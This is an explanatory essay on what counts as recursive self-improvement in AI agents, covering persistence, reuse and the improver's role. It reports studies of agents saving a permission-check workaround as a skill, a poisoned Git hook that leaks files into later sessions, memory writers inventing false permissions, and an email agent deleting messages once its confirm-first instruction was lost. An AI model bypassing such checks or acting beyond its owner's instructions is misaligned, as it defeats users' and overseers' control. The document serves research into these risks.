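# What counts as recursive self-improvement: lasting change, reuse, and taking part in the next round of improvement

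## The idea and the parts of an improving system

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to improve the means of its own later improvement. An ordinary learning system gets better at some task, such as translation or chess. A recursively self-improving system would also get better at improving itself, or would build a successor that does. The idea dates from the 1960s and was mostly theoretical for decades. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an active area of development, in which AI systems generate training data, accumulate experience for reuse and revise their own tools. Companies and researchers use the term in different senses, and much of the confusion comes from treating different kinds of change as the same, which an example can help to distinguish.

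A coding agent that repairs bugs is built around a language model, a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use does not change. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. It gives the model a bug report, such as a complaint that a calendar program shows some appointments a day late, lets it edit files and run tests, and determines when it stops.

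- **(a) It retries until a patch passes.** Two patches fail the project's tests. The third takes account of the user's time zone and passes. The calendar program has changed, but the agent has not: when the session closes, its weights, prompts and files are what they were before.
- **(b) It saves a note or a tool.** The agent adds a line to its memory file, to the effect that dates off by one often point to a time-zone fault, and saves a small script that reruns tests under several time zones. Something in the agent itself has now changed and outlasts the task.
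- **(c) It uses that note on a later bug.** A week later a payroll program misdates its statements. The harness loads the note, the agent runs the script first, and the first patch works. The agent need not store anything new here. What changes is the course of the later job.
- **(d) It rewrites the rules by which it learns from failures.** So far the rule was to write down, after each success, what had worked. Going through a month of logs, the agent finds most of its notes too particular to help. It replaces the rule: after each failure, record the cause, try the resulting note on two old bugs, and keep the note only if it helps. The change is to the procedure that produces notes.
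- **(e) It uses the rewritten rules to make its next rewrite.** The new rules have left it with a record of causes, including the causes of bad notes. It drafts a further version of the rules from that record and tries the draft on old cases before adopting it. The rules change again, and this time an earlier revision by the agent helped to produce the new one.

Someone who watched only the share of bugs repaired could not tell which of these had happened. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, similarly notes that better performance after practice can come from adaptation within the current episode, from a capability kept across tasks, or from a change to the learning process. A change at a later step does not necessarily make the agent better, since the new rule at step (d) could be a bad one.

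### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

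Good's argument depends on the word "all". A machine that outdid everyone at medicine and law but not at engineering would not meet the definition, and the conclusion would not follow. The machine does not have to change its own code, since the better machine may be a separate one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, reads Good this way, as describing a feedback process in technological development. That process could span a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

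Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described feedback within a single system. His "seed AI" has access to its own code and enough general intelligence to work on it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides self-improving processes into an improver and a content base, the material it works on. Human culture is one of his examples of a *weakly* self-improving process. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so the content base grows faster and faster, but human brains stay much the same. In a *strongly* self-improving process, improvements to the content base directly improve the improver's intelligence. As a seed AI becomes more intelligent, it becomes more able to originate new self-improvements.

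By this standard the coding agent at step (c) is still on the weak side. Its memory file may grow, and old notes may even help it write new ones, but the process that turns experience into notes stays fixed. (The line is harder to hold here than in the case of culture, because a language model reads its notes while it works, so that some of the content base ends up inside the improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) offers formal criteria that address this by comparing an improver that has its acquired knowledge with the same improver deprived of it.)

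Yudkowsky was also cautious about how much would follow from a first success. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, can make many improvements with a fixed set of routines, but once it has applied them everywhere they fit, it can improve nothing further. A young seed AI could be in a similar position. A gain in its general intelligence might let it improve some component a second time, with no guarantee of a third. He expected human programmers to dominate the process entirely in the early stages.

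The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a mathematical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that contains a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites worth making. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. The proof has to establish one inequality:

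u(carry out this rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

Here u is a formal measure of expected future success that accounts for the computation used. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side is harder to exceed than it looks, because leaving the program as it is lets the search continue, and so includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that exceeds it is therefore worth making at once. From this, Schmidhuber derives a theorem that the change is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and its measure of success. The proof also has to cover how the rewrite affects all the later self-modifications that depend on it.

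Some such proofs could be easy. If a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, the machine needs to prove only that the gain exceeds the small overhead of making the change, without calculating either exactly. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Later engineers gave up the guarantee that every change would be useful. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical approximations, and that some rely only on their scores on external benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

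Step (a) would not count as recursive self-improvement for Good, Yudkowsky or Schmidhuber. By retrying, an agent could fix ten thousand bugs without designing a better machine, raising its own ability to improve, or changing its own program. The three disagree about what is required. Good's machine need not change itself if it designs a better one. Yudkowsky requires the intelligence doing the improving to increase. Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite its proof searcher but does not have to. One of the self-changes he lists only alters how the machine divides its time between searching for proofs and acting. Another deletes the searcher, which suits environments where the best policy is to repeat one action forever.

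### One round of change

The changes to the agent in the running example, and the rewrites of a Gödel machine, go through the same cycle. Call one pass through it a round: proposals for changing a system come in, something judges them, and the system keeps or discards each one. Gong and colleagues have a notation for this that suits present-day agents. They write the state of the system at round t as

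S(t) = (B(t), A(t), θ(t))

where θ stands for the model's weights and A for its stored artifacts, such as memory, skills, tools and workflows. B is the computational substrate, meaning the hardware and the basic software that runs on it. The coding agent's time-zone note and its script both belong to A.

A round begins with some experience X(t), here the log of patches that failed and patches that passed. An updater U(t) uses the state and the experience to generate a set of candidate changes, perhaps three differently worded notes. An evaluator J(t), which is whatever test, score or judge decides whether a proposed change is better, guides the selection of one candidate, Δ*(t). Commitment then installs it:

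S(t+1) = F(S(t), Δ*(t))

F stands only for the act of installing a change. Gong and colleagues point out that this formulation does not assume that an accepted change makes the system more capable or safer. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose classification Zhang and colleagues summarize, gives the example of polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without improving it.

The project's tests judge patches to the calendar program, whereas the evaluator J judges whether a note will help with next month's bugs. At step (b) the agent saved its note without any such check, which amounts to having an evaluator that accepts every note. The rule adopted at step (d), with its trial on two old bugs, is the first real check of a note's usefulness.

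In this notation, the updater U and the evaluator J are not part of the state S. In steps (b) and (c), the state gains a note and the agent uses it, while U and J stay fixed. Step (d) replaces both U and J. Whatever turns U(t) into U(t+1) is the improver, which can be a person, a fixed program or the AI system itself. If an engineer had read the logs and typed in the same new rule, the files would be identical, but the improver would be the engineer.

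*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also separates updates to a learner's capability from updates to the process that produces that capability. In its account, the recursive connection occurs when a revised process governs later capability updates. Its example is a robot that gets better at grasping with practice. The robot also changes the process if it finds that its practice included too little experience of objects slipping, changes how it samples practice or uses feedback, and then trains under the changed scheme.

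Updater, evaluator and improver are roles, and one language model can fill all of them. The roles also don't depend on where in the system a change is made. Zhang and colleagues sort changes by layer: the prompt, the memory or skill library, the weights, and the scaffolding code, which is the program code of the harness. A change to the weights doesn't always count for more than a change to a text file. An agent that retrains its model every night on that day's repaired bugs, always by the same recipe, changes θ but not U, while the short edit at step (d) changes U and leaves the weights as they were.

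### Local, persistent and recursive

Gong and colleagues distinguish three forms of improvement. *Local improvement* revises behaviour within an episode and retains nothing, as at step (a). *Persistent system adaptation* carries an update into later interactions, which requires both steps (b) and (c). *Recursive development* modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates, which the coding agent does at step (d). They mark the last boundary by contrasting a workflow with the procedure that searches for workflows or approves them. Revising a workflow changes how the agent carries out tasks, whereas revising the approval procedure changes which updates the agent will later accept.

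The paper is about safety, and its examples show why the boundaries matter. Two coding agents find the same workaround to bypass a permission check. One produces an unsafe response and keeps nothing. The other stores the workaround as a skill, receives a high score for the task, and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on records of that work may also learn the workaround. Worse, an agent might change its procedure for admitting skills so that new ones skip security checks. The stored workaround affects the tasks that use it, while the weakened procedure can affect many later updates, including ones unrelated to permissions.

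Three dimensions underlie the three forms. Persistence is how long the effects of an update last. Mutable scope is what the system can modify, from a single output up to the evaluator and the updater. Loop closure is how much of a round of improvement the system carries out without outside intervention, from generating tasks to committing changes. Gong and colleagues stress that the dimensions need not increase together and do not represent levels of intelligence.

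A system's capability, the scope of what it can change about itself, and the extent of human involvement can vary independently. A very capable model that keeps nothing between sessions improves only within each session. A mediocre model that is allowed to edit its own learning rules is engaged in recursive development, even if it edits them badly. One agent might draft new learning rules every week but install them only after an engineer approves, so it has wide scope while people remain part of the loop. Another might add to its memory for a year without human review, but its scope is narrow because it cannot change the rule that governs those additions.

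Yampolskiy's classification, by contrast, ranks systems by level. Weak recursive self-improvement, in which a system optimizes its performance within a fixed algorithmic framework, ranks above bare self-modification. Strong recursive self-improvement, in which the system's ability to improve itself also improves, ranks above both. Gong and colleagues' dimensions separately cover what changed, how long the change lasted and who did the work, so a system may be advanced on one dimension but not on another.

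A Self-Improving Coding Agent describes a system that revised its own orchestration code (the part of a harness that directs the model's work) and reports better benchmark results. Gong and colleagues count that revision as persistent modification. In their view, whether it is also recursive development depends on how the revised code affects the agent's later update procedures, which a benchmark score does not show.

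A coding agent that rewrites its learning rules once, at step (d), meets their definition because it has modified the procedure for future updates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which covers systems that adapt while in use, describes a more demanding closed loop in which the system proposes a change, evaluates it, and keeps it if it succeeds, and the modified system then takes part in the next cycle. For the coding agent, taking part in the next cycle is step (e).

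## Better output or lasting change: the test of persistence

The coding agent that retries until a patch passes has improved its answer without changing itself. Much research aims at this kind of gain, some of it under names that suggest more. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one language model write an answer, criticize it and rewrite it. A first prompt gives the model the task and produces a draft. A second shows the model its own draft and asks for feedback that is specific enough to act on. A third asks for a new version:

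y(t+1) = M(p, x, y(0), fb(0), …, y(t), fb(t))

Here M is the model, p the instruction to refine, x the task, y(t) the current draft and fb(t) the feedback on it. M has no index t because the same model writes every draft. The loop stops when the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough, or after at most four iterations. In one example, the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The draft adds them one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 could be used instead, and the next draft uses it.

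GPT-4 succeeded in making 27.3% of test programs faster in a single pass and 36.0% using the loop. In dialogue, judges preferred its refined replies 74.6% of the time. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models were bad at noticing their own mistakes. For 94% of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics exceeded five points. Each revision also helped less than the one before. On a task that required writing a sentence containing a long list of concepts, average scores rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7.

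None of this carries over to the next task. Someone who brings GPT-4 another slow program starts from the same model and has to run the loop again to get the same benefit. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Self-Refine as a way to use more computation while a model is in use, with no further training.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to spend it. The model produces N answers and a scorer picks the best. If each attempt at a bug passes the tests with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

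1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, this comes to about 0.89. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts by one model tend to fail in similar ways. Search methods use computation more selectively by extending several partial solutions, scoring them, and dropping the weak ones early. Both approaches can greatly increase the share of bugs repaired without changing p, the agent's chance of fixing the next bug in a single attempt.

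### The reset test

To separate these gains from lasting ones, we can end the episode, start a fresh task, and check whether anything about the system differs from before the episode. If nothing does, the improvement was local. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the local case as "The next task starts from the same agent," and warns that retrying is easy to mistake for learning.

The test is about the system's state, meaning its weights, stored artifacts and underlying software, and not directly about its behaviour. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged agent may repair on Tuesday a bug that defeated it on Monday. Conversely, a note in a folder that no later task opens is a persistent change, even though it makes no difference to anything. (Whether a stored change gets used is a separate matter.)

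The test requires care because state can survive in places the tester has not thought to clear. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment in which every task starts in a new container, an isolated computing environment, with a new conversation. Files, running processes and chat history disappear when the task ends. Only a library of saved skills passes from one task to the next, so any later change in behaviour must come through it. One of the agents they tested, Hermes, has a background process that writes skills into its home directory, where they would survive if only the conversation were cleared. The researchers therefore gave Hermes a separate home directory for each series of tasks, and for the final session they rebuilt its skills from the exported library alone.

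Persistence alone does not make a change self-improvement. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lists it as one of five properties of controlled self-improvement. The other four are that the agent wrote the change, a measurement validated it beforehand, a safeguard protects what previously worked, and a signal measured in use triggered the change. A developer's typing error in a settings file persists after a reset but has none of these four properties.

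### Where a change can live

**Notes** are text that a later task reads. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies agents that keep track of who may do what in an organization. In its incremental set-up, one model, the memory writer, receives the existing memory and the latest block of messages and writes a replacement of limited size. It cannot reread earlier messages. If the replacement fails a validity check, the writer gets one chance to repair it. If the repair also fails, the old memory stays. Another model later receives the memory along with a request, and acts without access to the original history.

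**Skills** are saved procedures for a recurring kind of job. In the environment that Mao and colleagues built, a skill-writing method reads the records of the last three tasks and adds or edits skill files. When a new task begins, a retrieval step picks the skills that look relevant and makes them available to the agent. A skill therefore affects only the tasks it is retrieved for.

**Tools** are programs that the agent runs. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models with frozen weights play chess, starting each game with a fresh context. After 16 training games, the same model reviewed the moves, results and errors and proposed revisions to an inventory of Python tools, strategies and notes. A revision entered the inventory if it was well formed and its code ran, but nobody checked at that point whether it helped the model win. The next games began with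 the revised inventory.

**Harness code** controls the agent. Pi, a harness described in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, has four built-in tools and loads everything else as extensions from a folder. The agent writes an extension file into the folder, reloads it and continues with the new function. The harness can find the file there in later sessions. Code and memory are separate stores even when the same agent uses both. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents revised their own code over several generations and could also read records of earlier episodes. When the experimenters withheld the records, average success on a software repair benchmark fell by 2.1 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. The edited code still carried forward, so erasing such an agent's records would not return it to its starting point.

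**Weights** change through training. In a case study from *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent first revised its harness, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, from 82.0% to 85.0%. It then wrote 48 training examples, each a prompt paired with a completion. Training on such pairs adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those completions. The newly trained model scored 88.0% in the revised harness. Both the harness and the weights had now changed, and resetting one would not have undone the change to the other.

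Mistakes are easier to undo in some of these places than in others. A person can read a memory file and delete a line, but an error that training has spread across many weights can affect unrelated predictions, and the practical remedy is often to restore a saved copy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* recommends changing as little of the system as necessary, and avoiding lasting changes to large parts of it when the feedback is unreliable or recovery is difficult.

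### How much evidence, and for how long

How long an update lasts doesn't depend on how much experience went into it. An agent can write a permanent note after a single bug, or adapt to thousands of examples and discard the result an hour later. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* therefore separates the *supervision horizon*, the range of evidence used for one update, from the *persistence horizon*, how long the system keeps the result.

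Its examples include two methods for adapting image classifiers to unfamiliar pictures. MEMO makes several altered copies of a single picture and adjusts all the model's weights so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more confident. The model then classifies the picture, and the usual procedure restores the original weights before the next one. Tent adjusts a small set of weights after each batch of pictures, also to make the predictions more confident. Tent's update rule doesn't determine how long the adjustments last, so one team might restore the weights whenever a new kind of picture arrives, while another might let the adjustments accumulate indefinitely.

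The survey calls the first arrangement *episodic persistence*. The changed state lasts for a bounded unit of use, such as one input or one editing session, and then the system resets it. Under *continual persistence*, the state carries forward through the whole stream of use. Resetting prevents an error from spreading beyond the unit where it occurred, but it also discards whatever the system learned there. A continual system accumulates both errors and learning. Its weights may drift, its memory may fill with outdated entries, and what it stores about one user may leak into another user's session. Some methods fall in between. CoTTA, for example, keeps adapting to a changing stream but resets randomly chosen weights to their original values as it goes.

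### Cases that turn on the boundary

Episodic persistence passes the reset test if the test comes in the middle of the episode, but fails if it comes at the end. Several awkward cases follow this pattern.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents an algorithm that trains a model on a single hard problem, such as making a low-level program run faster than the best known version. At each step, the algorithm selects an earlier solution from a buffer, has the model modify it, scores the result, adds the attempt to the buffer and trains the weights on it. At the end, it returns the best solution found. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the main product is the trained model. Here it is the solution, and the changed weights are no longer needed once the run ends. If we test for persistence from one problem to the next, and the original weights are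 restored in between, the improvement is local, however much training took place. If we test from one attempt to the next, it is persistent, because the hundredth attempt comes from a model that the first ninety-nine have changed. If the operator keeps the final weights for the next problem, the change is persistent by both tests.

Suppose the coding agent keeps a list of failed patches while it works on the calendar bug, and the harness deletes the list when the bug is closed. The list is persistent memory if each attempt counts as an episode, but not if the episode is all the work on the bug, because the list is then deleted when the episode ends. The same applies to the growing record of drafts and feedback in Self-Refine. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* places methods that update an external memory during extra computation in the overlap between learning and scaling.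 It counts changes in a running model's state, such as the intermediate results a language model caches while it writes, only if feedback drives them.

*An episode that lasts for weeks.* An agent might handle a company's bugs for six weeks in one unbroken session. When its conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness compacts it, replacing the older parts with a summary. If the only reset comes at the end of the session, everything the agent picked up in those six weeks counts as local. I doubt many people would call it local when the agent's latest repair draws on something it noticed a month ago. Placing a boundary after each bug is more informative, and it makes the summary part of the persistent state. The summary has the weaknesses of a memory file. Cerruti and colleagues cite an incident from February 2026 in which compaction removed an owner's instruction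 that an email agent confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

*Outputs logged now and used later.* A company records its agent's sessions in March and trains a new model on them in September. The logging does nothing for the agent that customers use in April, so that agent fails the test. The survey attributes such gains to training and not to improvement in use, because the benefit arrives only through a separate, offline process. But someone could draw the system more widely, to include the company's logs and training process, and put the boundary at each new release. On that description the system kept something in March and changed because of it in September. (How far a model trained on its own outputs takes part in its own improvement is a further question.)

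I don't see how to settle these cases without first deciding where an episode begins and ends. "The agent improved itself over six weeks" can be true if an episode is one bug and false if it is one session, so anyone claiming lasting improvement has to say which they mean. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly calls for evaluations to specify what persists across interactions. The chess study does this in one sentence, stating that the conversation and temporary files are discarded after every game while the inventory is kept.

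### Keeping a change does not make it a good one

The same study shows that what an agent keeps may not improve its performance. Singh and colleagues tested each version on separate games that the model could not learn from. In the harder chess setting, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5 points out of 100 to an average of 73.3 over the last five of its 20 rounds of revision. Several other models had the same opportunities to revise their tools and notes but stayed close to their starting scores. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the last round, when an error in making a tool caused its performance to drop sharply. In NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, GPT-5.6 Luna's average score fell from about 210 to about 120. The reset test does not distinguish useful tools and notes from useless or harmful ones.

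### Why persistence matters for safety

Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that both get around a permission check, but only one saves the workaround as a skill. After a reset, the other agent would have to find the workaround again. The agent with the skill may use it for a user who has asked for nothing improper, and removing whatever prompted the original failure will not prevent this. An evaluator that checks only whether the task was completed will count the workaround as a success, which is a reason to keep the skill. Neither agent has changed how it learns, so the danger arises well before any recursion.

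To establish this kind of persistence, Gong and colleagues would remove the original source and check whether its effects remain, while controlling for repeated exposure. Without these steps, an agent that keeps receiving the same bad instruction looks just like one that has stored it.

The experiment by Mao and colleagues comes close to this design. Each series of 21 tasks alternates malicious tasks with related harmless ones, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook, which is a script that runs automatically during version control. This hook sends local configuration files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard. Many tasks later, someone who wants only the standard hooks gets one that sends out the files. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. All 21 wrote unsafe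 skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session, whereas agents with no saved skills caused almost none on the same tasks. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. All the agents ran on one underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7, so results might differ with other models.

Retained experience can also become unreliable without an attacker. Gong and colleagues use the term *experience contamination* for inaccurate, biased or hostile information that enters what an agent keeps for future decisions. For instance, an agent may save a strategy that worked but leave out the conditions that made it safe.

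Cerruti and colleagues give an example in which an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, up to 6,000 dollars, and later narrows the permission to lunches. An entry in the company's purchasing software, which has no authority over permissions, then lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The memory writer merges this label into the permission, and a later order for 6,000 dollars of refreshments looks legitimate. With incremental updates to structured records, memory writers created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests, and the acting models followed a false permission in 99.0% of trials. Correcting only the memory removed nearly all of the resulting unauthorized actions, which is good evidence that the fault was in the record. An incremental writer cannot go back to the source, so it carries early mistakes forward. The average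 rate of unauthorized actions was 27.7% with incremental updates, against 0.8% when the writer saw the whole history at once.

Even memories of harmless work can weaken an agent's safeguards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models with no memory produced no unsafe responses on one test, but produced some once they had a store of past experience. In another experiment, safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed, so a shorter trial would have missed the collapse. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) used a simulated household to test agents whose memories came only from benign tasks. Attacks on these agents succeeded much more often after the first stretch of learning, and no model returned to its initial level of safety.

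A change can also be safe when the system saves it and become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models make permission-checking programs more efficient. One improved program stored the result of a check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed. It passed every test and was more efficient. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. The improved program kept acting on permissions that had been withdrawn, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

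In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because it relied on scores from the old tests, even though its archive contained a correct program every time. GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing in all 22. When the experimenters updated the stored scores to reflect the new rules, the system chose a program that was correct according to the original set of tests in all 48 runs, though independently composed tests still found unsafe behaviour in three.

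## Stored or used: the test of reuse

A change can survive a reset without helping with any later task. The coding agent noted that dates off by one day often point to a time-zone fault. When the payroll bug arrives a week later, the harness may fail to load that note, or the agent may read it and ignore it. The agent may also follow the note into the time-zone code when the real fault is a rounding error, and take longer than it would have with no memory at all. The memory file is identical in all three cases, so we can't tell which one happened by inspecting it.

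*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saved a rule but never consulted it. In an earlier session, the agent had learned that outside observers could appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the underlying notes. When a user later asked it to share a planning note with the people who should receive it, the agent looked up the note and sent it to all four participants, including one observer. In another case, an agent learned that a release freeze had moved from June 14 to June 16. When a user asked for the date in a later session, the agent replied that that day's note didn't give one and suggested asking someone else.

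Memory can also do harm when the agent uses it. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) tests for several such failures. A stored preference may change the answer to a question of fact, or affect matters it was never meant for. A stored claim may override better evidence in front of the model. The tests also put the same questions to a model without a memory system, since it too gets some facts wrong and those errors should not be attributed to memory.

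### Running the same tasks with and without

Establishing reuse takes two runs of the same later tasks, one with the stored item and one without it. The second run is a *frozen control*: one acquired component stays at its earlier version, here an empty memory, while everything else stays the same. For a family of related tasks, Xue and colleagues measure the gap

Δ = S(with) − S(without)

where S is the average score on the later tasks, from 0 to 1. Comparing an agent's later scores with its own earlier ones would be simpler, but the later tasks might be easier, or their wording might give the answer away. Xue and colleagues do record how agents perform on first contact with a task family, but they don't use that score as the baseline. Their two runs share the prompt, the grader, the tools and the random seed.

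The comparison with and without memory also needs equal compute budgets, because reading and searching a memory takes extra computation, which can raise scores by itself. Suppose the coding agent repairs a certain kind of bug with probability 0.2 per attempt, and its notes raise this to 0.3 but double the computation per attempt. With the same computation, the agent without notes could make two independent attempts and use the project's tests to identify a success, giving it a 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 chance of repairing the bug. The notes do affect the agent's work, but at equal budgets it does better without them.

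Even a fair comparison can show a gain that did not come from the intended memory. An agent might get the right answer from a misleading clue, or from an old file that happens to agree with the new rule. Xue and colleagues therefore add control episodes that remove the earlier state, insert irrelevant information, or offer the agent an outdated memory or the wrong skill. They also compute a mechanism score from the agent's files and logs by averaging five measures: whether the agent saved the right item, whether it retrieved and applied it correctly, whether it replaced outdated information, whether the benefit persisted on less similar tasks, and how little irrelevant material it saved. They treat a high score as a sign, but not proof, that the gain came from the intended memory. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would delete or corrupt a single saved item and measure what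 changes.

### What memory adds in practice

PAST-Bench contains 26 scenarios with 204 episodes in all. Each episode starts with a cleared conversation, and only memory files, skills and other stored records carry over. Xue and colleagues ran seven models in Hermes, the agent with the background process that writes skills. Every model scored higher with its memory on. The overall gain ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7, which rose from 0.53 to 0.66, to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, which rose from 0.51 to 0.75. The size of the gain depended heavily on what the later task required:

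| What the later task required | Smallest gain among the seven models | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Repeating a saved procedure | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Looking up evidence already in memory | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Replacing outdated information | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Of these, procedures are the closest to learning how to do something, and most models gained much less on them than on facts. In some Hermes sessions the agent solved the task but never saved the solution as a skill, so the procedure stayed in an old transcript where later sessions didn't find it.

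The harness matters as much as the model. With the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, turning memory on lowered the score of a harness called Agent-Zero by 0.08 overall and by 0.27 on recalling facts. It raised the score of another harness, nanobot, by 0.13, the same gain as Hermes. But most of nanobot's gain came from replacing outdated information, and its score on procedures fell. Its logs also gave weaker evidence that it had saved and then read the right items, with a mechanism score of 0.57 against 0.64 for Hermes.

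A larger gap between the scores with and without memory doesn't always mean a better agent. When a task depended on something earlier, one modification to Hermes blocked it from answering until it had consulted its memory. The average score with memory on fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gap still widened, from 0.13 to 0.17, because the score without memory fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38.

Language models generated all the PAST-Bench tasks, the researchers checked them, and a language model graded the open-ended answers. On 48 samples, the model's grade was within 0.25 of the average human grade about 69% of the time. Score differences of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore mean little, and Xue and colleagues draw no conclusion from one of 0.02. They report tokens and running time separately and don't list them among the conditions the two runs share, so the differences in score between the runs may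 include some benefit from extra computation.

Results are more mixed where each task is a self-contained question. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned standard benchmarks into streams of questions. After each answer, the model learns whether it was right and updates its memory before the next question. The aim was to test whether models reuse a method, such as the quadratic formula, rather than just recall the solutions to one particular equation.

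Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 in the baseline condition. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that stores reusable strategies and briefly summarizes what it retrieves, it averaged 0.52 in both versions tested. With Agent Workflow Memory, which stores workflows, it averaged 0.48. The averages combine gains and losses. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the first version of Dynamic Cheatsheet raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.23, or about three more problems out of thirty. On philosophy questions, it lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.65. A much simpler method, which retrieves similar past tasks and puts them in the prompt, averaged 0.59.

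The best results came from ReMem, a method designed by Wei and colleagues, on tasks that take many actions, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house. At each step the model can think, act or revise its memory, discarding entries that look unhelpful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 78% of these tasks with ReMem, against 24% in the baseline condition. Memory accounts for only part of that gain, because ReMem extends ReAct, an earlier design that alternates thinking and acting but keeps no learned procedures, and ReAct alone reached 57%. ReMem's gain over ReAct is 21 percentage points, which is substantial but much smaller than its 54-point gain over the baseline. Dynamic Cheatsheet reached about 50%, twice the baseline but below ReAct.

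ReMem also finished the household tasks in fewer steps, averaging 11.5 against 22.6 for a simpler comparison agent. But the model may think and revise its memory several times before each action, so the step counts don't establish that the two agents used equal computation.

Reuse worked best where the tasks in a stream resembled one another. The correlation between their similarity and ReMem's gain was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude. Results also depended on what the memory held. With Gemini, the simple retrieval method succeeded on 59% of household tasks in the main experiment, but only 25% when the memory also held failed attempts. ReMem, which can prune its memory, fell only from 66% to 57%.

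### Reuse for learning

In these experiments, an agent draws on its memory while it does a task. A stored item can also help to train a learner, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls this a *later-learning benefit*. Let L₀ be a learner at its starting point, P the procedure that trains it, A the retained item, and J the result on a common test. The item has a later-learning benefit if

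J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀))

On the left, P trains the learner with access to A. On the right, P trains a learner without A, from the same starting point and with the same resources, and both learners take the same test. For the coding agent, A might be its log of five hundred repairs. An experimenter would give two copies of a model the same amount of training, let only one learn from the log, and test both on bugs that neither had seen.

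Stored material that helps an agent do tasks may not help train a new model, and the reverse can also be true. A list of exact fixes may help an agent when an old bug returns, yet be of little use in training a new model to handle unfamiliar bugs. A long record of failed patches may clutter the agent's prompt but make good training material. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes similar mismatches in robotics, where two robots that are about equally good at a task can collect training data of very different value. Adding more data that a robot has generated itself often brings only modest gains, which level off and can even reverse.

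A robot may gain little from new data if it collects more of the grasps it already makes well. It may also have no way to use what it learns, as when it refines its model of contact but its controller cannot act on the improved predictions. A lesson can also stop being useful, for instance when someone replaces the gripper.

The timing of the test also affects the answer. Forward transfer, a common measure, tests a learner on a new task before it trains on that task. This would miss the benefit if the learner started no better than the one it is compared with but learned much faster. LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation, averages success over the course of training on each new task, which comes closer to measuring a benefit to later learning.

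Procedure P is the same on both sides of the inequality. A benefit to later learning therefore shows that the log is good teaching material, but does not show whether the system has found a better way to teach.

### Reuse as work saved

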